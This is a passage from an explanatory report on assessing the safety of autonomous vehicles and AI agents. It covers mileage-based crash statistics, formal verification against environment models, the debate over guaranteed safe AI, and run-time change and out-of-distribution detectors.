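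Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo also had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers, but there were only three, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

Waymo's own analysis and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but they use very different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The lower rate covers the whole urban area and isn't corrected for unreported crashes, which probably explains much of the gap. The agreement between the two results is reassuring, but an assessor who combined one study's crash count with the other's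 benchmark could greatly overstate or understate the reduction.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes that involved at least a suspected minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in its airbag crashes is similar to the reduction in its injury crashes.

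The operators also write the accounts themselves, which is a further weakness. Jang had a language model judge from these accounts whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. For 512 crashes, another field on the form named a police agency. In 237 of those, the model answered no and the account did not mention the police. Studies based on such accounts may therefore undercount reportable crashes.

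Waymo is also the only operator that publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's claim to be more than 10 times safer than the average human driver. The figures above would support a claim of 20 times for serious injuries, 6 times for all injuries or 3 times for police-reportable crashes.

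### When more of the road is icy

Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a failure. The rule of three gives a bound of 1 failure in 100 million miles. If 0.1% of those miles were icy, the cars have driven only 300,000 miles on ice, so for icy roads the bound is 3/300,000, or 1 failure in 100,000 miles. The other 299.7 million miles are evidence about ice only if the assessor has a separate reason to think the cars handle both surfaces equally well.

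Now the fleet expands north, and ice rises to 5% of its miles. The old record is compatible with a car that never fails on clear roads and fails once in every 100,000 miles on ice. In the new conditions, that car would fail at a rate of 0.05 × 1/100,000 per mile, or once in 2 million miles. The overall bound is fifty times worse only because more of the miles are on ice.

| Icy share of future miles | Overall bound supported by the old record |
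|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 failure in 100 million miles |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 20% | 1 in 500,000 |

In general, the bound worsens by the largest factor by which any condition's share has grown. With 5% ice, the fleet needs about 15 million failure-free icy miles to restore the original bound, and another billion miles on clear roads would not help.

The published record has gaps of this kind. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and its comparison covers only surface streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 62 happened on dry roads, but nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads, so these figures do not show that they drive well in the wet.

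A software update, like a change in the weather, can change an autonomous vehicle's failure rate. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that each release changes the risk abruptly, whereas a population of human drivers changes gradually. Waymo mostly pools miles across releases because splitting them would reduce statistical power. If the current release has driven 10 million of a fleet's 300 million failure-free miles, those 10 million alone support an upper bound of only one failure per 3.3 million miles. Counting the earlier miles requires an argument that the new release is at least as safe as the earlier ones, and Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover such cases.

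### Why 3,000 cars are not 3,000 independent trials

A larger fleet collects miles faster. In the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, Derek Jones asks why the RAND calculation assumes only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of the 400 years in that calculation.

The difficulty is that the cars share software, maps and weather. If a map update puts a stop line in the wrong place, every car that uses the junction can make the same mistake on the same morning. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*. For m cars whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the fleet's average is larger than for independent cars by a factor of

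1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 3,000 cars and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is 1 + 2,999 × 0.01, or about 31. The fleet therefore provides as much information as about 97 independent cars. Its 300 million failure-free miles count as about 9.7 million independent miles, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100 million miles to about 1 in 3.2 million.

When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 between cars means that if one car fails on a given day, each of the others has about a 1% chance of failing that day too. In a fleet of 3,000, about 30 more cars would fail. Failures then come in bursts of around 31, so a clean record is evidence about how often bursts happen. A burst too rare to have appeared yet can still do 31 times as much damage as a single failure.

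Adding cars cannot overcome this, because the effective number of cars approaches 1/ρ, which is 100 here, as m grows. Jones's 100,000 cars would provide barely more evidence than 3,000 cars would. More time on the road helps if conditions vary from day to day, but it helps less if the cause is a software fault that lasts for months.

The assessor also cannot estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because she has no failure times to compare. She has to examine what the cars have in common. Punctures are nearly independent from car to car, so a large fleet gives a good estimate of their rate, but a fault in the braking program is not independent at all, because every car runs the same program.

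### When a fleet average describes one car

A fleet's average failure rate predicts one car's future rate if the car has the same hardware and software as the others, drives on the same mix of roads and weather, and will keep doing both throughout the period predicted. A thousand cars tested on one day in July do not meet those conditions, because they have not driven on ice and, if all are new, have no worn sensors.

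An average failure rate can also hide differences between cars. Suppose a fleet has one failure per million miles, and all its failures come from the 1% of cars with a misaligned sensor. Those cars fail once every 10,000 miles and the rest never fail, so the fleet average is not the risk a passenger faces in either kind of car.

Differences between cities matter in the same way. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles overall, but 0.52 in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Actuaries handle this by giving each city a *credibility weight*, the share of its estimate that comes from its own record, and the rest comes from the group average. Even with 116 million Waymo miles in four cities, the weights in Jang's insurance paper were between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from the group average. Over 90% of the miles were in three metropolitan areas, and Jang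 warns that a new city is not a random draw from the same distribution.

One failure can also force an operator to shut down its whole fleet. Teoh and colleagues recall that a single crash was enough to end Uber's driverless programme, after its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's, after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. An average of crashes per mile leaves out this risk, as the delivery robot's average per trip did.

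### Hazards that the fleet has not met

The rule of three gives no bound on the failure rate under a condition absent from the old miles, such as traffic with electric scooters when the logs predate them.

Even if no new kinds of hazard arise, a long record can leave most rare ones undiscovered. Suppose a city contains 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a fleet meets each kind once in a billion miles on average, so it meets some hazard about once every million miles. After 300 million miles, there is a 74% chance that the fleet has never met a given kind. If engineers perfectly fix every kind it has met, the cars will still meet an unfamiliar one about once every 1.35 million miles. Each fix also changes the software, so the assessor must judge again how much the earlier miles count.

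Two papers from 1993, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. As Zhao and colleagues summarise the problem, some systems need to be so reliable that it could take an infeasible amount of failure-free operation to gain enough confidence in them. If a car's target is one fatal event in 10 billion miles, the rule of three requires 30 billion miles without one. That is about 110 times Waymo's published total, and the car and its surroundings would have to stay the same throughout.

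Such a system may still be safe, but the argument implies that confidence in it has to come partly from sources other than past operation, such as evidence about its design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's safety subsystem, which may do little more than bring the car to a safe stop, could be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. Road tests could then add to the assessor's existing confidence.

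### What to ask of a mileage claim

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend that assessors write down *defeaters*, specific reasons to doubt a claim, and then look for evidence that addresses each one. For a claim such as "300 million miles without a serious crash", an assessor can start by asking what counted as a serious crash and whether the operator chose that definition before seeing the results.

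She should then check that the rates she is comparing use the same units. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and collide with each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet also has a rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo points out that comparing this with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the driverless car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, when it is equally dangerous.

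The next things to check are how many miles the current software drove, in which months and on what kinds of road, whether a safety driver was in the car, and who decided which incidents to leave out. A falling number of take-overs by safety drivers is not a substitute for this information, since Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on an extrapolation of that trend.

The assessor also needs to know what kind of failure each entry records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one software version in one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not show how many were missed dangers.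 Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. They propose logging each decision with the software version and the operating conditions. Someone must also work out what would have happened without each intervention, because a car that brakes and stays safe might have been safe without braking.

Outsiders cannot yet answer many of these questions. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every operator to publish its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. An assessor could then compare those miles with weather records and estimate how many were driven in icy conditions.

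## Verifying behaviour against a model of the environment

Formal verification can provide some evidence about a system's design that an operating record lacks. Engineers state a property, such as "the car never enters the junction on a red light", and prove mathematically that the system has it. The proof covers every behaviour the system could show, including those no test has tried. But what an agent does depends on its surroundings, so the proof is about the agent combined with an *environment model*, a mathematical description of those surroundings. A car with a valid proof can still crash if the road differs from the model.

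### From a requirement to a proof

The work starts with a requirement. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a roadmap from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. Checking this directly would mean putting an unverified car on the road for a very long time. Engineers therefore break it down into requirements on the sensors, the brakes and the control software, and write each one in a formal language. *Temporal logic* adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within 600 steps" to ordinary logic. For example, the formula

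P≤0.0001 [ F≤600 collision ]

means that the probability of a collision at some point in the next 600 steps is at most 0.0001.

Next, the engineers model the environment as a set of states and the events that lead from one to another. They can include an event's probability if they know it, or allow the event to happen at any time if they don't.

A program called a model checker then examines the combined system. Suppose a traffic light has three colours, a car is approaching, waiting or crossing, and a pedestrian is present or absent. That makes 18 combinations. The checker starts from the initial state, follows every possible event to the next state, and continues until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it prints the sequence of events that led there, which engineers can use to find the fault. If it finds no such state, the rule holds for runs of any length.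 Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so thirty such facts give over a billion. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model, which can remove a detail that causes an accident.

The last step is to list the assumptions, for instance that the light always shows amber before red. A proof that allows events in any order does not require stationarity. It holds whether pedestrians step out once a week or once a minute, as long as the model includes every kind of event that can occur.

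### The agent's decisions and their effects

Engineers can avoid modelling the road by proving a narrower claim about only the agent's decisions. Suppose a car has a separate decision program that keeps a list of facts, such as "lane blocked", and uses them to pick a manoeuvre. A model checker can give this program every possible combination of facts and confirm that it always brakes when "lane blocked" is on the list. The check needs no model of traffic because it covers every input that traffic could produce.

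The proof does not establish that the list is correct. If floodwater looks like wet asphalt, "lane blocked" never goes on the list, and the car drives into the water without violating the verified property. To prove something about effects in the world, engineers have to assume, for example, that the sensors detect every blockage at least 60 metres ahead and that the car can stop within 50 metres. Ignoring any delay, these assumptions and the verified property together imply that the car stops in time. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from physics and testing.

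Verifying the decision program separately helps after an accident, because investigators can then concentrate on the sensors, the brakes and the assumptions behind the verification. This only works if the facts the program uses are explicit. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no list of facts to check. Leahy and colleagues consider verifying decisions that rely on opaque AI components an unsolved problem.

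### A blocked lane

Some properties require a probability. Suppose a car works a shift of 600 minutes. In each minute, the lane ahead becomes blocked with probability 0.0001, and when the car brakes, the brakes fail with probability 0.001. If they fail, the car hits the obstacle and the run ends; otherwise, the lane clears and the car continues.

The probability of a collision in any given minute is q = 0.0001 × 0.001, or one in 10 million. Let x(k) be the probability of a collision in the next k minutes. With no time left, x(0) = 0. Otherwise, the car either collides in the coming minute or survives it and faces the remaining k − 1 minutes:

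x(k) = q + (1 − q) × x(k − 1).

Over 600 repetitions, the probability of a collision is 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.00006, which is one collision in roughly 17,000 shifts. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do the same kind of calculation for much larger models.

The model greatly reduces the data an assessor needs. By the rule of three, showing directly that collisions happen at most once in 10 million minutes would take 30 million collision-free minutes, or 50,000 shifts. With the model, she can show that blockages happen at most once in 10,000 minutes after 30,000 minutes without one, or 50 shifts. Another 3,000 brake tests without a failure would show that the brakes fail at most once in 1,000 times. Each bound has 95% confidence. But she has to assume that the brakes work as well in a real emergency as on the test track, and that nothing outside the model can cause a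 collision.

### When nobody knows the exact rate

If the assessor has watched the street for only 300 minutes, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the blockage rate of 0.01 per minute, a hundred times the earlier figure. She can use an *interval* model, which specifies a range for each probability. If the blockage rate is anywhere up to 0.01, the risk per shift is at most 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

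*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form as a game. The agent chooses an action, then an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose that braking on a wet road leads to a crash with probability between 0.001 and 0.01, a skid with probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and a clean stop with probability between 0.7 and 0.95. The model checker first gives each outcome its minimum probability, which adds up to 0.751, and then assigns the remaining 0.249 to the worst outcomes first. The crash rises to its maximum of 0.01 and the skid to 0.2, which leaves 0.79 for the clean stop. The model checker repeats this for every state and action, updating its estimate of how bad each state is, until the estimates settle.

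Interval models are particularly useful when the environment changes. Suilen and colleagues report a proof that, for a large class of these models, the worst case is the same whether the probabilities are fixed but unknown or vary over time. In the blocked-lane example, the chance of surviving any given minute is at least 1 − 0.00001 as long as the blockage rate is at most 0.01, so the bound of 0.006 holds even if the rate drifts or jumps. The designer therefore doesn't have to assume that the rate stays constant, only that it never exceeds 0.01. An interval based on 300 quiet minutes in June gives her no reason to believe that the rate will stay below that limit in November.

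The brakes may change too. If a storm makes them fail once in 20 times while blocking the lane at a rate of 0.01, a full shift in the storm carries a 26% risk of collision. The assessor could widen the interval for brake failures to include this, but could then guarantee only that the risk is at most 26%, even for a town where the two problems never coincide. Suppose that in this town storms bring down trees but leave the brakes at one failure in 1,000, while frost weakens the brakes but lanes are rarely blocked. The risk per shift is then 0.6% in storms and 0.3% in frost. The bound is still 26%, because separate intervals allow the highest rates of blocked lanes and brake failures to occur together.

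Ruling out that combination requires modelling how the probabilities depend on each other, which can make the calculation much harder. Suilen and colleagues explain that the time needed to evaluate a policy grows only polynomially with the size of the model when the intervals are independent, but that the problem is NP-hard with arbitrary dependencies, so no efficient general method is known. Another option is to model storm and frost as separate environments, with the car staying in one of them throughout.

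### How small errors add up

Intervals cover errors in the numbers, but the model may also be missing something. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple bound. Suppose that a policy provably satisfies a property for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the policy then satisfies the property with probability at least

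(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the proof itself allows some risk, the assessor adds the two risks together.

| Chance per minute that the model is wrong | Most this can add to the risk of a 600-minute shift | Most this can add over 250 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.006% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.06% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.8% | nearly 100% |

The calculated risk of 0.00006 (0.006%) is therefore informative only if the road departs from the model less than about once in 10 million minutes, or 19 years of continuous driving. To confirm this from road experience alone, the assessor would need about 30 million minutes without a departure. The model was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary, so she needs some other reason to think it is complete, such as a physical limit or a closed track.

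The bound is pessimistic because it treats every departure from the model as a disaster, when many do much less damage. If the true blockage rate is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the risk per shift only doubles to 0.00012, because the brakes still work 999 times out of 1,000. An error about the brakes could matter far more, so an assessor should spend most of her effort checking the parts of the model that describe safeguards.

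### What the IEEE roadmap found open

Leahy and colleagues are especially concerned about events that nobody thought to put in the model. They note that engineers cannot model what they don't know about, and that the problem is worse when the environment changes over time or the agent changes it. A factory robot largely avoids this problem because its owner controls its surroundings.

Engineers also find it hard to connect proofs about different parts of a system. A rule such as "stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian" involves camera signals, a decision and a braking system. Engineers may verify each part separately and still be unable to prove that the car follows the rule. The models need checking as well. Software testers can measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but Leahy and colleagues say that engineers still need equivalent measures for models.

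Another open problem is what to conclude when a car brakes worse than expected. It may be on ice, outside the conditions it was approved for, or it may be on an ordinary road and the braking model was wrong all along. In the first case the car should get off the ice, while in the second every proof that used the braking model is in doubt. The roadmap calls for methods that can distinguish the two. It also suggests that an agent that learns might one day update its own verification, though someone would then have to verify the updating mechanism.

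More recent work has made progress mainly on uncertain probabilities. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends interval methods to a much wider range of temporal properties and provides probabilistic guarantees when the intervals come from sampled data. It also finds that allowing a probability to be zero makes a sharp difference. If a blocked lane has at least a one-in-a-million chance of clearing each minute, a waiting car will eventually get through with probability 1. If the minimum is zero, the lane can stay blocked for ever. The paper shows that verification then becomes like a game and needs a special kind of automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether a run satisfies the property.

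Other papers deal with several agents at once, which matters for a car that shares a junction with other automated cars. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers strategies that must work across a range of possible systems, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) considers agents that act at the same time. But interval models all start from a fixed list of states. A designer can use them to calculate what happens if lanes are blocked ten times as often, but not what happens if a bridge collapses, unless the list includes that state.

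### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend verification to much more capable AI systems. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

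Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that tests cannot provide strong enough guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car's good mileage record can also go out of date, for instance if human drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

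They don't expect one perfect model of everything. Engineers could write some models by hand and use machine learning to produce others for experts to check. Where people's behaviour is too complicated to predict, the model could specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under all of them. For a driverless car, they propose a rulebook and models of traffic, weather and people, along with run-time checks on the models' assumptions and a simpler backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

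A clearer specification would help even if the proof were imperfect, because regulators and the public could see which risks the developer had accepted and challenge its assumptions.

### Can anyone model an open world?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time identifying specific threats. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what they don't know.

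Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate such objections. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This works for known gaps in the model, but Dietterich's objection is about unknown ones. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing for a car, which can kill someone without any plan. A safety proof also has to cover everything that could go wrong, while a capable planner needs only one plan that works.

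Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are accurate enough to justify the word "guaranteed".

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a better answer, which is that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Such a model is called a *sound over-approximation* because it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more.

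A car that takes two seconds to stop might have a model in which people can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Nobody more than 6 metres from the car's path can reach it before the car stops, so the car can drive on while everyone is farther away than that. This proof doesn't depend on why people cross roads. But an electric scooter travelling at 7 metres per second covers 14 metres in two seconds, so the car may hit a rider who starts 10 metres away. Raising the model's limit to 7 metres per second restores the proof, but the car must then be ready to stop whenever anyone is within 14 metres, so it would hardly move on a busy street.

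Whether a model can allow enough possibilities to be true and still rule out enough for the agent to be useful depends on the task. The essay concedes that guaranteed safe AI is best suited to areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing electrical grids. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, which seem to include much of city driving.

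The essay also recommends proving less about the distant future. A car could repeatedly check that it will still be able to stop safely after its next two steps, and switch to a simpler controller if not, rather than verify a whole journey. This amounts to checking that every state the car enters is escapable. Forecasting errors don't build up, because the car measures its position again before each check. However, the checks don't help with a hazard missing from the model, since a model that leaves out black ice will get the stopping distance wrong every time.

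The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *safeguarded ai programme thesis v2*, the programme originally aimed, in 2024, to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA (2025) cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without its help. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the core mission remains the same, and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both are easier to model than a street because people design the programs and chips.

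### The argument from non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) raise a broader objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, and their argument would also rule out a complete world model. In their view, organisms and their environments are complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and have no stable set of possible states. Such systems are non-ergodic, so a record of one history does not show what will happen in general. A machine-learning model may make few errors on data like its training data, but that does not guarantee it will be accurate when the system produces something different.

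Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system and that a computer could calculate its behaviour given the right equations and starting conditions. They deny that anyone can obtain these, since a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Even a perfect simulation would produce only one of the brain's possible histories.

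The argument relies too heavily on non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith's own example of the coin-toss game is non-ergodic but statistically predictable. Anyone can calculate the probability of each level of wealth after 1,000 rounds, because the coin never changes. The blocked-lane model also contains a trap, and a model checker can calculate the chance of falling into it. Conversely, constant roadworks can make a road network unpredictable even though every street remains reachable. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the coin-toss game does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the obstacle is that these systems keep producing new kinds of states, which makes them non-stationary and the model's list of states incomplete.

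Stated that way, the objection is serious for anyone trying to prove that a car will never harm anybody in any city, but much weaker against limited claims. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist and that computers can run them. A proof that a car can stop within the distance it can see needs a partial model of tyres, brakes and sensors, but not a model of the driver behind. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not rule out using partial models to prove some useful safety properties, though Dalrymple and colleagues have not shown that such models are strong enough for the most ambitious ones.

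### What survives when the model is wrong

A proof shows that a system has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. When an assumption fails, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the system. The system may still be safe, but the assessor needs another reason to think so. How much assurance she loses depends on what the proof assumed.

| What engineers proved | Changes it can withstand | What makes it inapplicable |
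|---|---|---|
| The decision program always brakes when "lane blocked" is on its list | Any change in the road or traffic | New decision software, or a hardware fault |
| No possible order of events leads to a collision | Events becoming more or less frequent | An event missing from the model |
| The risk per shift is at most 0.006 | Any blockage rate up to 0.01, even a varying one | A higher blockage rate, worse brakes or a new cause of collisions |
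| The risk per shift is 0.00006 | None that alters the collision rate | A change in either rate |
| The car can stop safely after its next two steps | Wrong forecasts of traffic later in the journey | Wrong sensor readings, or a wrong stopping distance |

The claim in the first row stays true under the most changes but provides the least protection, since a car can follow its decision rule perfectly and still drive into a flood. If engineers record which assumptions each proof depends on, they only have to redo the affected proofs when an assumption fails. For example, if worn tyres increase the stopping distance, engineers have to redo the proofs that used the old distance, but they can keep the proof that the decision program responds correctly to a red light.

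## Detecting change while the system is running

A list of the assumptions behind a proof is useful only if someone notices when one of them fails. Engineers can use a *run-time monitor*, a program that compares what the agent observes with what the assumptions predict. If a proof relies on a model of a car's braking, the monitor can record how far each stop differs from the model's prediction. One long stop may be chance, but twenty in a row almost certainly aren't. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but if the model has stopped being accurate, the car relies on it for longer.

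### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Let x be the error in the predicted stopping distance at each stop, measured in standard deviations. On the roads the engineers designed for, x averages 0. After a change, such as a slicker road surface, it averages 1 with the same spread.

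For each reading, the test calculates the logarithm of how many times likelier that reading is after the change than before it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this comes to x − ½, so a reading above ½ counts as evidence of a change and a reading below ½ counts against it. The test adds these values to a running total W, which it never lets fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + xₙ − ½).

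| Stop | Error x | x − ½ | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 (new surface starts) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.3 |

Without the floor at zero, a year of normal driving would build up a large negative total, and the evidence of a change would have to cancel all of it before the alarm went off.

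On average, each reading lowers the total by ½ before the change, so the total keeps returning to zero, and raises it by ½ afterwards. This average rise, D, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, which measures how easily they can be told apart from data. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2.

A designer who accepts one false alarm in N steps can set the threshold at ln N. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the average delay as about ln N / D. If N is 10,000 and the shift is one standard deviation, the threshold is 9.21, D is 0.5, and the average delay is about 18 steps.

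If each step after the change carries a 5% chance of irrecoverable failure, the probability that the agent fails within 18 steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

| Steps per false alarm | Threshold | Average delay in steps | Chance of failure within that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 14 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 28 | 76% |

The threshold ln N is slightly higher than necessary. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows only that the average time to a false alarm is at least N with this threshold. A designer who finds the exact threshold by simulation could cut the delay from 18 steps to about 15, but the chance of failure would still be 54%.

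A better test would not shorten the delay much. Xie and colleagues report a theorem showing that no test can achieve a delay much shorter than ln N / D as false alarms become rarer. The designer therefore has to improve the data or reduce the danger. A sensor with half the noise makes the same shift equal to two standard deviations, which quadruples D and cuts the delay to about 5 steps. If the car instead drives slowly enough to reduce the risk per step from 5% to 0.1%, its chance of failing within 18 steps falls to 1.8%.

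Small changes take much longer to detect. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation has a D of 0.005, which gives a delay of about 1,800 steps. Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but risks more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a shift of this size occurred at step 500, and a threshold of 2 happened to catch it after 60 steps. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at step 112.

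### When the designer cannot describe the change

To use CUSUM, the designer must specify how the readings will behave after the change. If she knows the type of change but not its size, the test can try every plausible size and use the one that fits best. This takes more computing because the test generally can't just update a single running total, so engineers often apply it only to recent readings. Another method compares the latest block of readings with blocks from normal operation, without modeling either.

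The Shewhart chart is a simpler, older test that checks each reading separately. To average one false alarm in 10,000 steps, it raises the alarm only when a reading is more than 3.7 standard deviations above the normal mean. It has about a 61% chance of catching a shift of four standard deviations at the first reading, but takes about 300 steps on average to catch a shift of one. A car could run both tests, since a burst tyre shifts the readings much more than a worn one.

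Real readings are also rarely independent. Ten long stops during one shower are weaker evidence of a lasting change than ten long stops on different days, and a test that treats them alike will raise too many false alarms. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that evaluates each reading based on earlier ones, but the designer must model how the readings depend on one another. False alarms also increase with the number of monitors. If a car has 100 monitors and each raises one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the car will have a false alarm about every 100 steps.

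### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

CUSUM works well for a number with a known normal range, but nobody can write down the probability of every possible camera image. Engineers instead use *out-of-distribution detectors*, which score how unfamiliar each input is. The algorithm for asking a mentor assumed a perfect detector. Real detectors often reuse the network that classifies the images. Some measure how far the network's internal features for a new image lie from those of the training images. Others treat low confidence in every class as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

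Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures unfamiliarity. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs does not need to learn how either differs from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane has a feature the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the network may confidently label it a cat.

In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a feature-based detector was then tested on whether it could pick out dogs. Given one dog and one picture from the familiar classes, the detector scored the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A network's confidence can also mislead, because it can be high on unfamiliar inputs and low on familiar ones. For example, a network may be unsure whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist,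 even if its training data contained many such men.

Part of the problem is the features themselves. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a detector in service would not have. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two in the harder tests. The researchers also argue that larger models, groups of networks and training on sample outliers do not fix the underlying mismatch.

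A detector that works well on one set of images may work poorly on another. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 17 image collections, using models that link images to text. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. Every detector accepted at least 89% of the unfamiliar images for at least one collection.

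The best detector also changed from one collection to the next. On bird photographs, one detector let through 2% of unfamiliar images and another 23%, but the second did better on ImageNet, a large general collection. One relied on how strongly an image matched any known class, and the other on how clearly one class stood out from the rest. De la Jara and colleagues combined both signals, which reduced one detector's average from 42.6% to 30.5%. They recommend testing a detector again whenever the type of image or the underlying model changes. These results give a designer good reason not to choose a detector from a published ranking, though they don't measure performance on a particular car.

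The 95% setting would also be impractical on a road. A detector that checks ten familiar images a second and rejects 5% of them raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A more tolerant setting would reduce false alarms but let through even more unfamiliar images.

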